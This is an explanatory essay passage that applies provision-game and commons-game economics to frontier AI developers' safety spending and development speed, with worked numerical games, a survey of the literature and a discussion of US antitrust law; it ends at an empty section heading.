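# Provision and commons game models of AI developers' investment in safety

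## Provision games and commons games

Developers, the companies that build frontier AI systems (the most capable of their day), largely decide for themselves how much to spend on safety and how much risk to run. Much of the resulting benefit or harm falls on others. Rivals can use a safety method that one developer paid for, and an accident at one developer can hurt people who never dealt with it. Economists and political scientists study such decisions as collective action problems, and they have two standard models for them. Both are games, meaning that they specify the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. In a provision game, each player contributes its own resources to a good that all enjoy, and is tempted to give too little. In a commons game, players gain by taking from, or endangering, something that all depend on, so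 they are tempted to take too much.

A developer faces the provision problem when it considers paying for safety research that its rivals can also use. Suppose it spends a year working out how to tell when a model is hiding its reasoning, and then publishes the method. The method makes its own products safer, but also those of every other developer, and they pay nothing towards the research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in research that would reduce them. One proposed solution is joint research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends as a defence against a race to the bottom.

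The same developer faces the commons problem when it considers moving faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Once the more capable firm gets too far ahead of what current safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so the leader's speed endangers the follower as much as the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports an objection from inside the industry: a developer that holds back may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Basic provision and commons games leave out this kind of contest, in which developers compete for a prize and better odds for one mean worse odds for another.

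### The terms and where they come from

The modern theory of public goods starts with the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of what he called collective consumption goods. One person can consume such a good without leaving less for others, a property economists now call non-rivalry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a grain of rice as an example of a rival good, since Sally cannot eat the grain that Bob has eaten, and a Bruckner symphony as an example of a non-rival one. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a separate test, excludability, which is whether anyone can keep non-payers out. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable, and national defence is the usual example. Fish in the open sea are rival and non-excludable, which makes them a common-pool resource. A film in a cinema is mostly non-rival but excludable, and economists call it a club good.

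Neither property is fixed. According to the encyclopedia, radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology made it possible to exclude people. The excludability of safety research can also change. A published method for detecting hidden reasoning is close to a pure public good. If the same method is kept in a locked repository, it is still non-rival but becomes excludable, and its owner could in principle sell access. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, his summary of a review written with Seth Baum, applies both tests to AI and observes that private and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rival. But any developer that does not buy the safety method runs its systems without it, and excluding that developer saves nobody any money.

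An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. Factory smoke is a negative externality, and a neighbor's orchard being pollinated by a beekeeper's bees is a positive one. AI safety spending can create positive externalities even within the industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the payments it receives do not cover all the surplus its investment creates. Negative externalities matter most when developers choose how fast to proceed. Part of the risk a developer creates falls on others (the hazard externality), and a developer that considers only its own payoff ignores that part.

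Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) applied the theory of public goods to groups. He argued that people who share an interest will not automatically act on it, because each can free ride, enjoying the result without contributing. The commons models have a separate origin. H. Scott Gordon argued in 1954 that fisheries nobody owns do badly because boats keep entering until no profit is left. Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) extended the argument to pollution and population and gave it the name still used today. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that the ruin predicted by the plain model does not always happen, citing communities that had managed shared resources by rules they made themselves. According to *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources*, some local institutions of this sort, which mix public and private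 practices, have lasted for hundreds of years.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The joint optimum is the set of choices that maximises the players' total payoff. In both provision and commons games the two differ, and the difference in total payoff measures how much the group loses when each player pursues its own interest.

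### Three small games for three developers

The numbers in these games are illustrations that keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated them from real companies. In each game, three identical developers choose once, at the same time. A developer's best choice is the point where a slight increase would bring exactly as much gain as loss. Economists call the equation for that point the first-order condition.

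**Provision.** Each developer spends some amount s on safety research that all three can use. Total spending is S. A developer's payoff is

10 ln S − s.

The natural logarithm, ln, stands for diminishing returns: every doubling of S adds the same benefit, about 6.9 to each developer. One more unit of spending costs the developer 1 and brings it 10/S. It stops spending when the two are equal:

10/S = 1, so S = 10.

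For the group, the same unit still costs 1 but brings 10/S to each of three developers. The joint optimum therefore satisfies

30/S = 1, so S = 30.

When each developer chooses its own spending, the three spend a third of what would be best for them jointly. If they split the cost equally, each gets about 19.7 in equilibrium and about 24.0 at the joint optimum. Even if they reached the joint optimum of S = 30, each developer would gain by spending less, because cutting one unit saves 1 and loses only about a third of a unit in benefit.

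The equilibrium condition determines total spending but not how the developers divide it. One developer could spend all 10 while the other two spend nothing, and none of them would have a reason to change. The developer that spends 10 would then get about 13.0, and each of the others about 23.0.

**Shared hazard.** Each developer now chooses a speed y, and Y is the total speed of all three. Speed earns its owner 6 per unit. The hazard grows with the square of total speed, and every developer bears it in full:

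6y − Y²/2.

One more unit of speed brings a developer 6 and adds Y to the harm it suffers itself. It keeps accelerating until

6 − Y = 0, so Y = 6.

For the group, that unit adds Y to the harm of each of three developers:

6 − 3Y = 0, so Y = 2.

With equal speeds, each developer in equilibrium earns 12 from its own speed and bears a harm of 18, for a payoff of −6. At the joint optimum, each earns 4 and bears a harm of 2, for a payoff of 2. Even if all three stopped, each would do better than in equilibrium, with a payoff of 0. But no developer gains by stopping alone. If the other two continue at a speed of 2 each, the one that stops earns nothing and still bears a harm of 8, so its payoff falls from −6 to −8.

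The conditions show the hazard externality. At the equilibrium speed, a small increase harms each of the three developers at a rate of 6, for a total of 18. The developer that speeds up counts its own 6 but ignores the 12 that falls on the other two.

Even the joint optimum may be too fast, since it ignores harm to everyone who is not a player. Suppose that people outside the three companies bear as much total harm as the companies do. The condition for the best total speed becomes 6 − 6Y = 0, and that speed drops from 2 to 1. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise count only their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses.

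**Divided resource.** In the classic commons game, what one player takes the others cannot have. Imagine that the three developers collect training text from the same free public websites, and that the sites' servers slow down as total traffic grows. Each developer collects an amount y, the total is Y, and each unit is worth 12 − Y to whoever collects it:

y(12 − Y).

One more unit brings a developer the current value of a unit, 12 − Y, but it also lowers the value of every unit the developer already collects, which costs it y. It stops when

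12 − Y − y = 0.

All three face the same condition, so all three take the same amount. Setting Y = 3y gives y = 3 and Y = 9. For the group, the loss applies to all the units that anyone collects:

12 − 2Y = 0, so Y = 6.

Each developer gets 9 in equilibrium and would get 12 at the joint optimum. Here a developer that stops using the servers gets 0 rather than a loss, because slow servers no longer affect it.

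| Game | Total in equilibrium | Payoff each | Total at joint optimum | Payoff each | What a little more by one developer does to another, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 10 | 19.7 | 30 | 24.0 | Adds 10/S |
| Shared hazard | 6 | −6 | 2 | 2 | Costs Y, whatever the other's own speed |
| Divided resource | 9 | 9 | 6 | 12 | Costs the other's own y |

*The payoffs assume that the three developers make equal choices.*

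### When giving and not taking are the same

A long line of experimental economics treats the provision game and one kind of commons game as a single game under two descriptions. The cleanest statement comes from Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*. In their Provision game, four people hold 20 tokens each and may put any number c into a group project. The experimenters multiply what is in the project by 1.6 and share it equally, so a token in the project brings 0.4 to each member. A player's payoff is

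20 − c + 0.4 × (the sum of all contributions).

In their Maintenance game the project already contains 80 tokens, and each person may withdraw any number w, up to 20. The payoff is

w + 0.4 × (80 − the sum of all withdrawals).

Substituting c = 20 − w makes the two formulas identical, because a player who withdraws 5 tokens leaves 15 in the project, which has the same effect as contributing 15. In both games, a token that a player keeps or takes is worth 1 to that player, while a token in the project is worth only 0.4. A selfish player therefore keeps or takes everything, whatever the others do. If all players are selfish, each ends up with 20. If they had all contributed everything, or withdrawn nothing, each would have had 32.

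The equivalence holds even when the story changes. Blanco, Haller and colleagues (2013), in *The Tension Between Private Benefits and Degradation Externalities from Appropriation*, use a game in which taking damages a shared fund, and they describe it as having the same structure as a linear public goods game. In one of their set-ups, each token a player takes is worth 1 to that player and removes 3.6 from a fund that four people share. The taker bears a quarter of that loss, 0.9, and so still gains 0.1 by taking the token.

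Wang and Szolnoki (2022), in *A reversed form of public goods game*, start from a student dormitory where each resident uses electricity freely and all split the bill. Each person's gain is optional and the cost is compulsory, whereas in a public goods game the cost is optional and everyone receives the gain. They find that the two games are equivalent when the players are alike but can produce different results when the players differ. In their simulations, differences between players generally hinder cooperation in the reversed game and help it in the original.

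That looks odd if the games are the same, but the relabelling explains at least part of it. Turning "take" into "refrain from taking" adds a constant to each player's payoff. Players who work out their own best choice can ignore the constant, but Wang and Szolnoki's simulated players tend to copy whoever is doing better. When players differ, their constants differ too, which can affect whom they copy. Whether developers mostly work out their own best choice or copy others is an empirical question, so even the linear equivalence is safest as a claim about incentives.

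### What rivalry changes

Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, object to treating the two dilemmas alike, arguing that the degree of rivalry is the fundamental difference between a public good and a common-pool resource. They built a version of each game with quadratic payoffs and the same optimum, but the equilibria still differed. In their earlier working paper, *The Role of Rivalry*, Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) make the stronger claim that, because of rivalry, no single game-theoretic structure can represent both. Dionisio (2006), writing for evolutionary ecologists, also denies that the tragedy of the commons and the public goods dilemma are symmetric and gives rivalry as the economic reason.

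This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the papers consider different kinds of resource. Gächter and colleagues explicitly set rivalry aside. In their Maintenance game, withdrawing a token lowers every member's payoff by the same 0.4, including that of a member who has withdrawn nothing. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud discuss rival resources such as fish, where one person's catch is no longer available to anyone else.

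The worked games show exactly where the line runs. Suppose that no developer can go faster than 4, and call the shortfall x = 4 − y its restraint, with X for total restraint. In the shared hazard game the payoff becomes

24 − 6x − (12 − X)²/2.

This is a provision game. Each unit of restraint lowers the payoff of the developer that shows it by 6, and all three developers benefit equally from the smaller hazard. The equilibrium is unchanged, since total restraint of 6 means total speed of 6. Restating the game in terms of restraint doesn't require linear payoffs, since the hazard here is quadratic, but linear games make the equivalence easier to see. Blanco and colleagues make the same point about nature conservation, where holding back from use amounts to providing a public good.

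Try it on the divided resource, again with a ceiling of 4 for each developer, and the payoff becomes

(4 − x) × X.

Total restraint, X, is now multiplied by the developer's own taking, 4 − x. A developer therefore benefits from the others' restraint in proportion to how much it takes, and a developer that takes nothing gets no benefit. Restraint is no longer a good that all developers enjoy equally, and relabeling cannot make it one.

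The important distinction is between harms that fall on players in proportion to their own use and harms that everyone bears in full, however little they use. Blanco and colleagues call the first kind congestion and the second degradation. Crowding on a fishing ground is an example of congestion, and a disaster that ends every developer's business is an example of degradation.

A shared hazard can be called a commons even though nobody is dividing up a resource. The usage goes back to Hardin, who described herdsmen overgrazing a pasture and then wrote that the tragedy reappears "in a reverse way" in pollution, where people put sewage, chemicals or fumes into the commons instead of taking grass out. Everyone breathes the same air, so a polluter has the same incentive as a herdsman, keeping the whole gain and bearing a fraction of the harm. Economists also call such a hazard a public bad, which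 fits the standard definition of a public good. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* describes a pure public good as equally available to everyone, whether people's enjoyment of it is "positive or negative". In the AI case, everyone depends on the absence of a disaster, and each developer's speed adds a little risk.

A limit can turn a shared hazard into a resource that developers have to divide. If a regulator capped total speed at 2, any speed one developer used would be unavailable to the others, and they would presumably start to argue over shares.

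### Starting points and remedies

Even where the algebra matches, the games differ in their starting point. The project is empty in the Provision game and full in the Maintenance game. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) describes the two as strategically identical under standard game theory, although its participants were somewhat more willing to give to the project than to refrain from taking from it. For AI, the starting point also determines what happens when nobody makes a decision. Safety research does not exist until someone pays for it. There has been no AI disaster so far, but ordinary commercial behaviour is enough to put that at risk, even if no one intends harm.

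The other difference is the natural remedy. For a provision problem, it is to pay for an act, by funding the research or rewarding those who do it. For a commons problem, it is to limit an act, by a cap or a charge. In the shared hazard game the two remedies can have the same effect, since a charge of 4 on each unit of speed or a payment of 4 for each unit of restraint brings total speed down to 2. But charging for speed only requires measuring it, while paying for restraint requires first deciding how fast the developer would otherwise have gone, which the developer has an incentive to overstate.

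The relabelling also works only when both descriptions refer to the same choice. Going slower is the same act as not going faster, but funding safety research is a different act, unless every researcher and chip that a developer takes off capabilities work goes to safety research, and vice versa. A developer with money to spare can pay for a great deal of shared research while still racing, and government funding for that research does not by itself slow anyone down.

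## The view that safety is an underfunded public good

People who hold this view argue that AI developers as a group spend less on safety than would be best for them, because rivals can use published results without paying. Finding out how to make an AI system safer takes skilled researchers, computing time and many failed experiments, whereas copying a published result takes much less.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier developers underspend on safety research because it has a large upfront cost and because its benefits spill over to firms that did not pay for it.

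An example with invented numbers shows how the problems of upfront cost, free riding and duplicated work differ. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models is worth 10 to each of three developers and costs 12 to develop. It is worth 30 to the group, but no developer will pay 12 to get 10. Now suppose the method costs 8. Any of the three would gain by paying for it alone, but each would gain more if another paid, so all three may wait. Secrecy prevents this free riding, but if each developer works out the method privately, they spend 24 in total instead of 8.

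### The theory of private provision

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents the standard model of voluntary giving to a public good. Each player contributes part of a budget to the public good and keeps the rest, taking the others' contributions as given.

Suppose three developers have budgets of 40 each. Each gives part of its budget to shared safety research and keeps an amount x for its own products. Total research is G, and products are worth more when there is more research behind them, so a developer's payoff is

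x × G.

Moving one more unit from products to research costs the developer G and brings it x. It stops giving when the two are equal:

x = G.

All three face this condition, so each keeps 30 and gives 10, and total research is 30. For the group, the same unit still costs G, but it raises the payoff of every developer, by an amount equal to what that developer keeps. If X is the total that all three keep, the joint optimum satisfies

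X = G.

The budgets add up to 120, so the best amount of research is 60, twice what the developers fund when each decides alone. If they split the cost of that amount equally, each developer's payoff would rise from 900 to 1,200.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that, under very weak assumptions, a game of this kind has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Here the budgets determine who pays as well as total spending, whereas the equilibrium in the previous section's simpler provision game fixed only the total.

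If the budgets change to 45, 40 and 35, each developer still keeps 30, the contributions become 15, 10 and 5, and total research is still 30. The developer with the biggest budget ends up no better off than the one with the smallest. Moving money between contributors changes neither total research nor what each developer keeps, as long as they all remain contributors. Peter Warr first established this neutrality result in 1983, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review it in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*.

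A bigger shift in budgets does raise total research, from 30 to 40 when the budgets are 80, 20 and 20. The large developer keeps 40 and gives 40. The small ones give nothing, because each would lose 40 and gain only 20 by funding another unit of research. Faias and colleagues cite a more extreme result from James Andreoni (1988), that when there are many potential contributors, only the richest one gives. So in this model underfunding is worst when developers have similar budgets, and a dominant developer partly reduces it out of self-interest.

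Like the other basic games, this model leaves out competition between developers. A developer may lose customers if its findings improve rivals' products, which gives it another reason to invest less in safety.

### What the public good is supposed to be

Writers on AI apply the term "public good" to different things. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied it to "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligent AI deployed for the benefit of humanity, in a future where governments lead the development. It compared the technical safety problems to defending the Earth from an asteroid, since one country's success would be enough and some country would often find the work worth funding alone. It expected a substantial attempt at these problems if there was no race, although it thought extra early work would still be very useful. AI Impacts worried more about restraint, because every country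 able to capture the benefits for itself would have to refrain from doing so. Its analysis therefore gives only weak support to the claim that safety research is underfunded.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) states that the safety of AI systems is a public good and applies the idea to training data. Some data probably makes models safer, but developers can free ride on one another's efforts to collect it, so the paper recommends that public data trusts identify such data and release it to everyone. It also argues that developers who spend more time collecting safety data are plausibly less competitive, but concedes that this depends on how consumers respond to safer products.

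De Neufville and Baum are more cautious and don't classify AI safety as a whole. Besides excludability and rivalry, they consider whether one actor's effort is enough or many must contribute. They review government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation as remedies, and doubt that any one of these can solve every problem.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, is the fullest treatment of this view. In their account, the inputs to safety research (computing power, funding and talented researchers) are rival and excludable, but the knowledge they produce is often neither. Intellectual property can delay the spread of findings, but they tend to spread eventually because the field is used to open preprints and open-source code. Blomquist and colleagues write only that markets "may" under-provide safety,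 which is fair, since they argue from incentives and do not measure the shortfall.

They also identify three difficulties with calling AI safety a global public good:

- **Responsibility.** Only a few developers and states have the power to make frontier AI safe. If safety is everyone's concern, it becomes harder to hold those few to account.
- **Entanglement.** Some safety work also advances capabilities, or requires advanced capabilities to carry out, so sharing it can spread the capabilities too.
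- **Development equity.** Safety requirements could hold back poorer countries that want to use AI against poverty, and could entrench existing inequalities.

The difficulty about responsibility is mostly rhetorical. The economics doesn't require equal contributions, and in the example above the developer with a budget of 80 pays for everything. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a great power could be what Olson called a privileged group, with enough resources and enough to gain to supply a public good whatever others do. But they also have a more practical worry that companies may invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away.

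There is a further ambiguity. "Safety" can mean knowledge about how to make AI safe, or it can mean the outcome, a world without AI disasters. If it means the outcome, work that no rival could ever copy is still a public good. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, has a simple version of this. A developer that buys an amount of safety s avoids causing a disaster with probability

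s/(1 + s),

and a disaster at any developer ruins the outcome for all. If two developers each buy 3 units, each avoids a disaster with probability 75%, and the chance that both do is about 56%. If one of them goes up to 9 units, the chance rises to 67.5% for both, although the other has learned nothing and paid nothing. This is the shared hazard game with restraint relabelled as a contribution. Only the claim about knowledge is special to the provision view.

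### Sorting the safety budget

How well that claim fits a developer's safety work depends on whether rivals could use the work and whether the developer could keep them from using it.

| Kind of work | Can rivals use it? | Can the developer keep them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Yes, given the skills to apply it | Not after publication |
| Evaluation tools | Mostly | Yes, by keeping the tests private |
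| Incident information | Yes, if their systems have the same weakness | Usually, until it leaks |
| Product-specific work | Very little | Mostly |

Published research fits this view best, though a rival can free ride on it only if it has people who can apply the method. Blomquist and colleagues observe that this expertise is scarce and concentrated in certain institutions and regions. A developer that expects its rivals to benefit can save money by not doing the research, or it can do the research and not publish it. Both choices contribute to the shortage of public knowledge, but funding directly addresses only the first.

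**Evaluation tools** are the software and test questions that developers use to find out whether a model can or will do something dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues list open-source versions among the things that people can share without loss of value. That holds for the software, but test questions can lose value if a developer trains on them, even by accident, because a good score then proves little. Whoever wrote the test therefore has a reason to keep it private. But developers that test only their own models may each miss different problems. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recommends that they test one another's models to find what each has missed. An outside tester that charges for its services would be another solution, and would make the private tests a club good.

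**Incident information** is different because much of it costs nothing to produce. A developer whose model breaks out of a test environment learns something that could save its rivals from the same accident, but telling them may embarrass the developer or attract lawsuits. More research funding won't change that, though legal protection for those who disclose, or a duty to report, might. One existing channel is the voluntary information-sharing arrangement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Felstead, very few details of how the arrangement works are public.

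**Product-specific work**, such as tuning one model's refusals or securing one company's servers, is of little use to rivals, so they have little to free ride on. Developers may still do too little of it because the harm it would prevent can fall on other people, which is a hazard externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. According to the report, the incentive to prevent harm is weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Funding shared research would not remove this externality.

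### Safety work that pays for itself

One objection is that developers already pay for a good deal of safety for their own reasons. A model that reliably does what users ask is a better product, and customers may prefer one they can trust. In Tsoy's game model, competition generally leads firms that build products on a supplier's language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

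Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives developers another motive to fund it. Blomquist and colleagues put reliability improvements in this group, along with technical alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) and methods for supervising systems at scale. They think other safety work, such as tools that detect harmful content, incident procedures, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms, is clearly separable from capabilities.

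Defenders of the view can accept all of this and narrow their claim. Developers will fund some safety work anyway in pursuit of performance, so the claim becomes that safety work is underfunded when it does not help a developer compete. For example, two projects might each cost 10. The first makes a model more reliable and brings its developer 12 in extra sales, so it goes ahead. The second produces a monitoring method worth 4 to each of three developers. It would also bring the group 12, but no single developer will pay 10 to get 4. Both projects would be listed as safety in a budget, but doubling the money for the first would not help fund the second.

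*Safety and performance with competing managers* suggests why the residue may not shrink as developers become more productive. In its two-developer examples, making safety cheaper leads both developers to buy more safety and more performance, while making performance cheaper raises performance and leaves safety unchanged. A developer that spent its savings on safety would protect its rival as much as itself, and the rival could spend its own savings on getting ahead. This result assumes that the cost of safety does not depend on performance. When the series instead makes safety harder to achieve in more capable systems, the result depends on the numbers chosen, and the author does not claim to know the right ones.

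The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. The size of a safety budget neither proves nor refutes it, because the test depends on what a developer would have spent for the sake of performance alone, which outsiders cannot see. Companies' own labels don't help much either, since Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which companies describe advances in capability as safety work.

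The entanglement of safety and capabilities research also weakens the case for sharing. Better methods in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help people oversee AI systems, but they could also make more powerful and riskier applications possible. A developer then has private reasons both to fund the research and to hide it, and publishing it may add to the hazard that everyone faces. The fact that rivals benefit from such research without paying for it is therefore not always a reason to do more of it.

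### Joint funding and antitrust law

If the residue is too expensive for one developer, several could pay for it together. Trout proposes doing this through insurance. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one that its policyholders own), would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. Insurers in other industries have funded safety research. One that covered every leading AI developer would save on claims wherever a new method prevented an accident, so it would not lose from spillovers between its clients. Trout doubts that such an insurer will emerge unless governments make the insurance compulsory. Trout works at an AI insurance company but states that the company did not fund the research.

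Developers could also agree to share the work. In the United States, such an agreement would be subject to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

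Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of antitrust law can deter even collaborations that a court would allow. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits. Its 2025 joint evaluation with OpenAI focused on models already on the market, and Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may be the reason, though a company has other reasons not to show an unreleased model to a competitor. Felstead cites no case of an enforcer challenging a safety collaboration. Antitrust also cannot explain why a developer fails to publish its own findings, since the developer can do that without anyone else's agreement.

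As of March 2026, joint research already had some protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and a company that loses a case pays actual damages instead of triple damages. The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a well-drafted safety project could qualify. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law altogether, but it is unclear how much AI safety research falls under it. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which Felstead wants them to reinstate with explicit protection for AI safety research. Developers can ask the Department of Justice to review a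 specific proposal in advance.

This protection does not cover agreements that limit output, which the research act expressly excludes. If several developers agreed to pause work on a dangerous type of model, a court could easily see that as a restriction on output, even though Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure. He proposes that Congress allow such limits if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review. Until then, American developers face much less legal risk when they jointly fund safety research than when they agree to slow down.

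## The view that developers impose too much shared risk

People who see a commons problem think the main danger is the speed of AI development, and that someone has to limit it. They think more safety research helps, but a developer still keeps the revenue from releasing a stronger model sooner, while rivals and the public bear most of the loss if the model causes a disaster. In the model of three competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Holding all three labs to the slower pace that is best for them as a group lowers it to 6%. These figures are illustrative, since the 75% comes from a forecasting group's scenario rather than data.

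### Deriving the hazard externality

Suppose that three developers go at speeds y₁, y₂ and y₃. Each creates a hazard h(y) that rises with its own speed, and it avoids causing a disaster with probability e^(−h(y)). A disaster at any of them ends the business of all three. If their accidents are independent, the chance that all survive is the product

S = e^(−h(y₁)) × e^(−h(y₂)) × e^(−h(y₃)).

Only the first factor depends on the first developer's speed. Differentiating with respect to y₁ therefore gives

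dS/dy₁ = −h′(y₁) × S.

Let V₁ be the first developer's stake, meaning what its business will be worth if there is no disaster. The stake grows with the developer's own speed, and its expected payoff is S × V₁. A little more speed changes that payoff by

S × V₁′ − h′(y₁) × S × V₁.

The first term is the gain from a bigger business and the second is the added chance of losing it. The developer speeds up until the two are equal. S appears in both terms and cancels:

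V₁′ = h′(y₁) × V₁.

For the group, the same extra speed endangers all three stakes:

V₁′ = h′(y₁) × (V₁ + V₂ + V₃).

The developer leaves out h′(y₁) × (V₂ + V₃), which is the hazard externality.

For example, suppose each of three developers has a stake worth 100 if it stands still, which grows by about 1% with each unit of speed, and that a developer moving at speed y adds y²/6000 to the hazard. Each developer then chooses a speed of 30, the chance of a disaster is 36%, and each has an expected payoff of 86. At the joint optimum, each moves at 10, the chance is 5%, and the expected payoff is 105, so all three would prefer the slower pace. But if two of them stay at 10, the third can raise its own expected payoff to 112 by returning to 30, which lowers the others' to 92.

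Because S cancels, the danger that rivals create has no effect on how fast a developer wants to go. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk enters every player's payoff in the same way and drops out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The derivation above, by contrast, gives a developer some reason to hold back, because its own speed adds to the danger it faces. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely or only changes who causes it.

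*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* expresses the externality in months of delay. If one of three labs delays by a month, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three did, yet that lab bears the full loss from its own delay. It therefore requires three times as much safety from a month of delay as the group would. With no contest for the lead, this higher requirement raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 12%, though in the paper's main case the contest adds far more.

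### Losses outside the industry

As before, the joint optimum leaves out everyone except the three companies. If the public's stake in survival, W, is nine times the companies' combined stakes, the condition becomes

V₁′ = h′(y₁) × (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + W).

The best speed falls from 10 to 1, and the chance of a disaster falls from 5% to about 0.05%. In this example, a cartel of developers that had solved its own commons problem would run about 100 times as much risk as it should.

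This counts the public's losses but not its gains. People may also benefit from getting better AI sooner, and the companies' payoffs don't include those benefits either. The coordinated pace is too fast for society only if extra speed increases the value of what the public has at stake by a smaller proportion than it increases the value of what the companies have at stake. That seems likely when the public's stake includes people's lives, but it is an assumption about values as much as about AI.

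The commons view also assumes that going slower is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a risky one in use. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up before each new step, but it also prolongs exposure to the current models. When the paper sets safety learning to zero, delay only adds exposure, and neither racing labs nor a coordinated industry would slow down. So the case for limiting speed depends partly on someone doing the safety research that, according to the provision view, nobody will pay for.

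### The Tragedy of the AI Commons

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies the idea to ethics guidelines for AI research, which rely on voluntary compliance. The players in its model are individual researchers, and the groups represent laboratories or university departments.

The simulated population has 100 researchers, in groups of between 1 and 20. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and either cooperates, by following the guideline, or defects. Cooperating costs a fraction c of the endowment, which might represent extra precautions or a lucrative defence contract turned down. The guideline succeeds in a group if at least n\* members cooperate, where n\* is a required fraction of the group, rounded up. If too few do, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment. The expected payoffs are:

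| | At least n\* cooperate | Too few cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 − c | 1 − c − rm |
| Defector | 1 | 1 − rm |

Behaviour spreads by imitation. At each step the simulation picks two researchers at random, and the first may copy the second. The probability of copying is

1/(1 + e^(5 × (own payoff − other's payoff))),

using the average payoff of each strategy. A researcher whose strategy earns 0.1 less than the other's copies it about 62% of the time, and one whose strategy earns the same tosses a coin. Some random switching, at a rate of 10%, stands for experiments and mistakes.

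A researcher's choice changes the outcome only when exactly n\* − 1 of the others cooperate. On average, then, cooperating pays better than defecting when

rm × (the chance that exactly n\* − 1 others cooperate) > c.

This condition follows from the payoffs in the table. The formula for average payoffs in the paper's appendix gives a different result because it omits a division by the share of researchers using each strategy.

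In a group of ten that needs five cooperators, with rm = 0.5, a member's chance of being the decisive fifth cooperator is about 25% if half the population cooperates. Cooperation then spreads as long as it costs less than about 12% of the endowment. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, the chance is below 1%, and even a cost of half a percent of the endowment is too high for cooperation to spread. Cooperation is therefore hard to start. It also stops spreading when nearly everyone cooperates, because the group will then succeed without any particular member.

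LaCroix and Mohseni find four patterns. In one, everybody defects. In two others, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, and the population spends most of its time near one or the other. In the fourth, which is rare, everybody cooperates. Lower costs always favour cooperation but do not guarantee it. Greater perceived risk also favours it. Only the product rm, the probability of a loss times its size, matters, so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of a tenth. Cooperation also does better in smaller groups.

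The risk in the model is the risk that researchers perceive, so LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. This advice is questionable because researchers who discover that a warning was exaggerated will probably discount the next one.

Despite the paper's title, the model is formally a threshold public good, meaning one that a group gets only if enough members contribute, and to which further contributions add nothing. Suppose again that the group needs five cooperators. If nobody else cooperates, no researcher gains by starting. If exactly five cooperate and rm is larger than c, none of them gains by stopping. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, whereas the shared hazard example above has a single equilibrium, in which every developer goes too fast.

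The title is still defensible, since one can relabel contributions as restraint and describe a commons that stays safe until too many people defect. But the model has no gradual hazard in which each increase in speed adds some danger. In the model, a group that falls short also harms only its own members. A developer's disaster could reach everyone, so the results are more informative about how a norm spreads among researchers than about how fast a company will choose to go.

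### If nobody divides the risk

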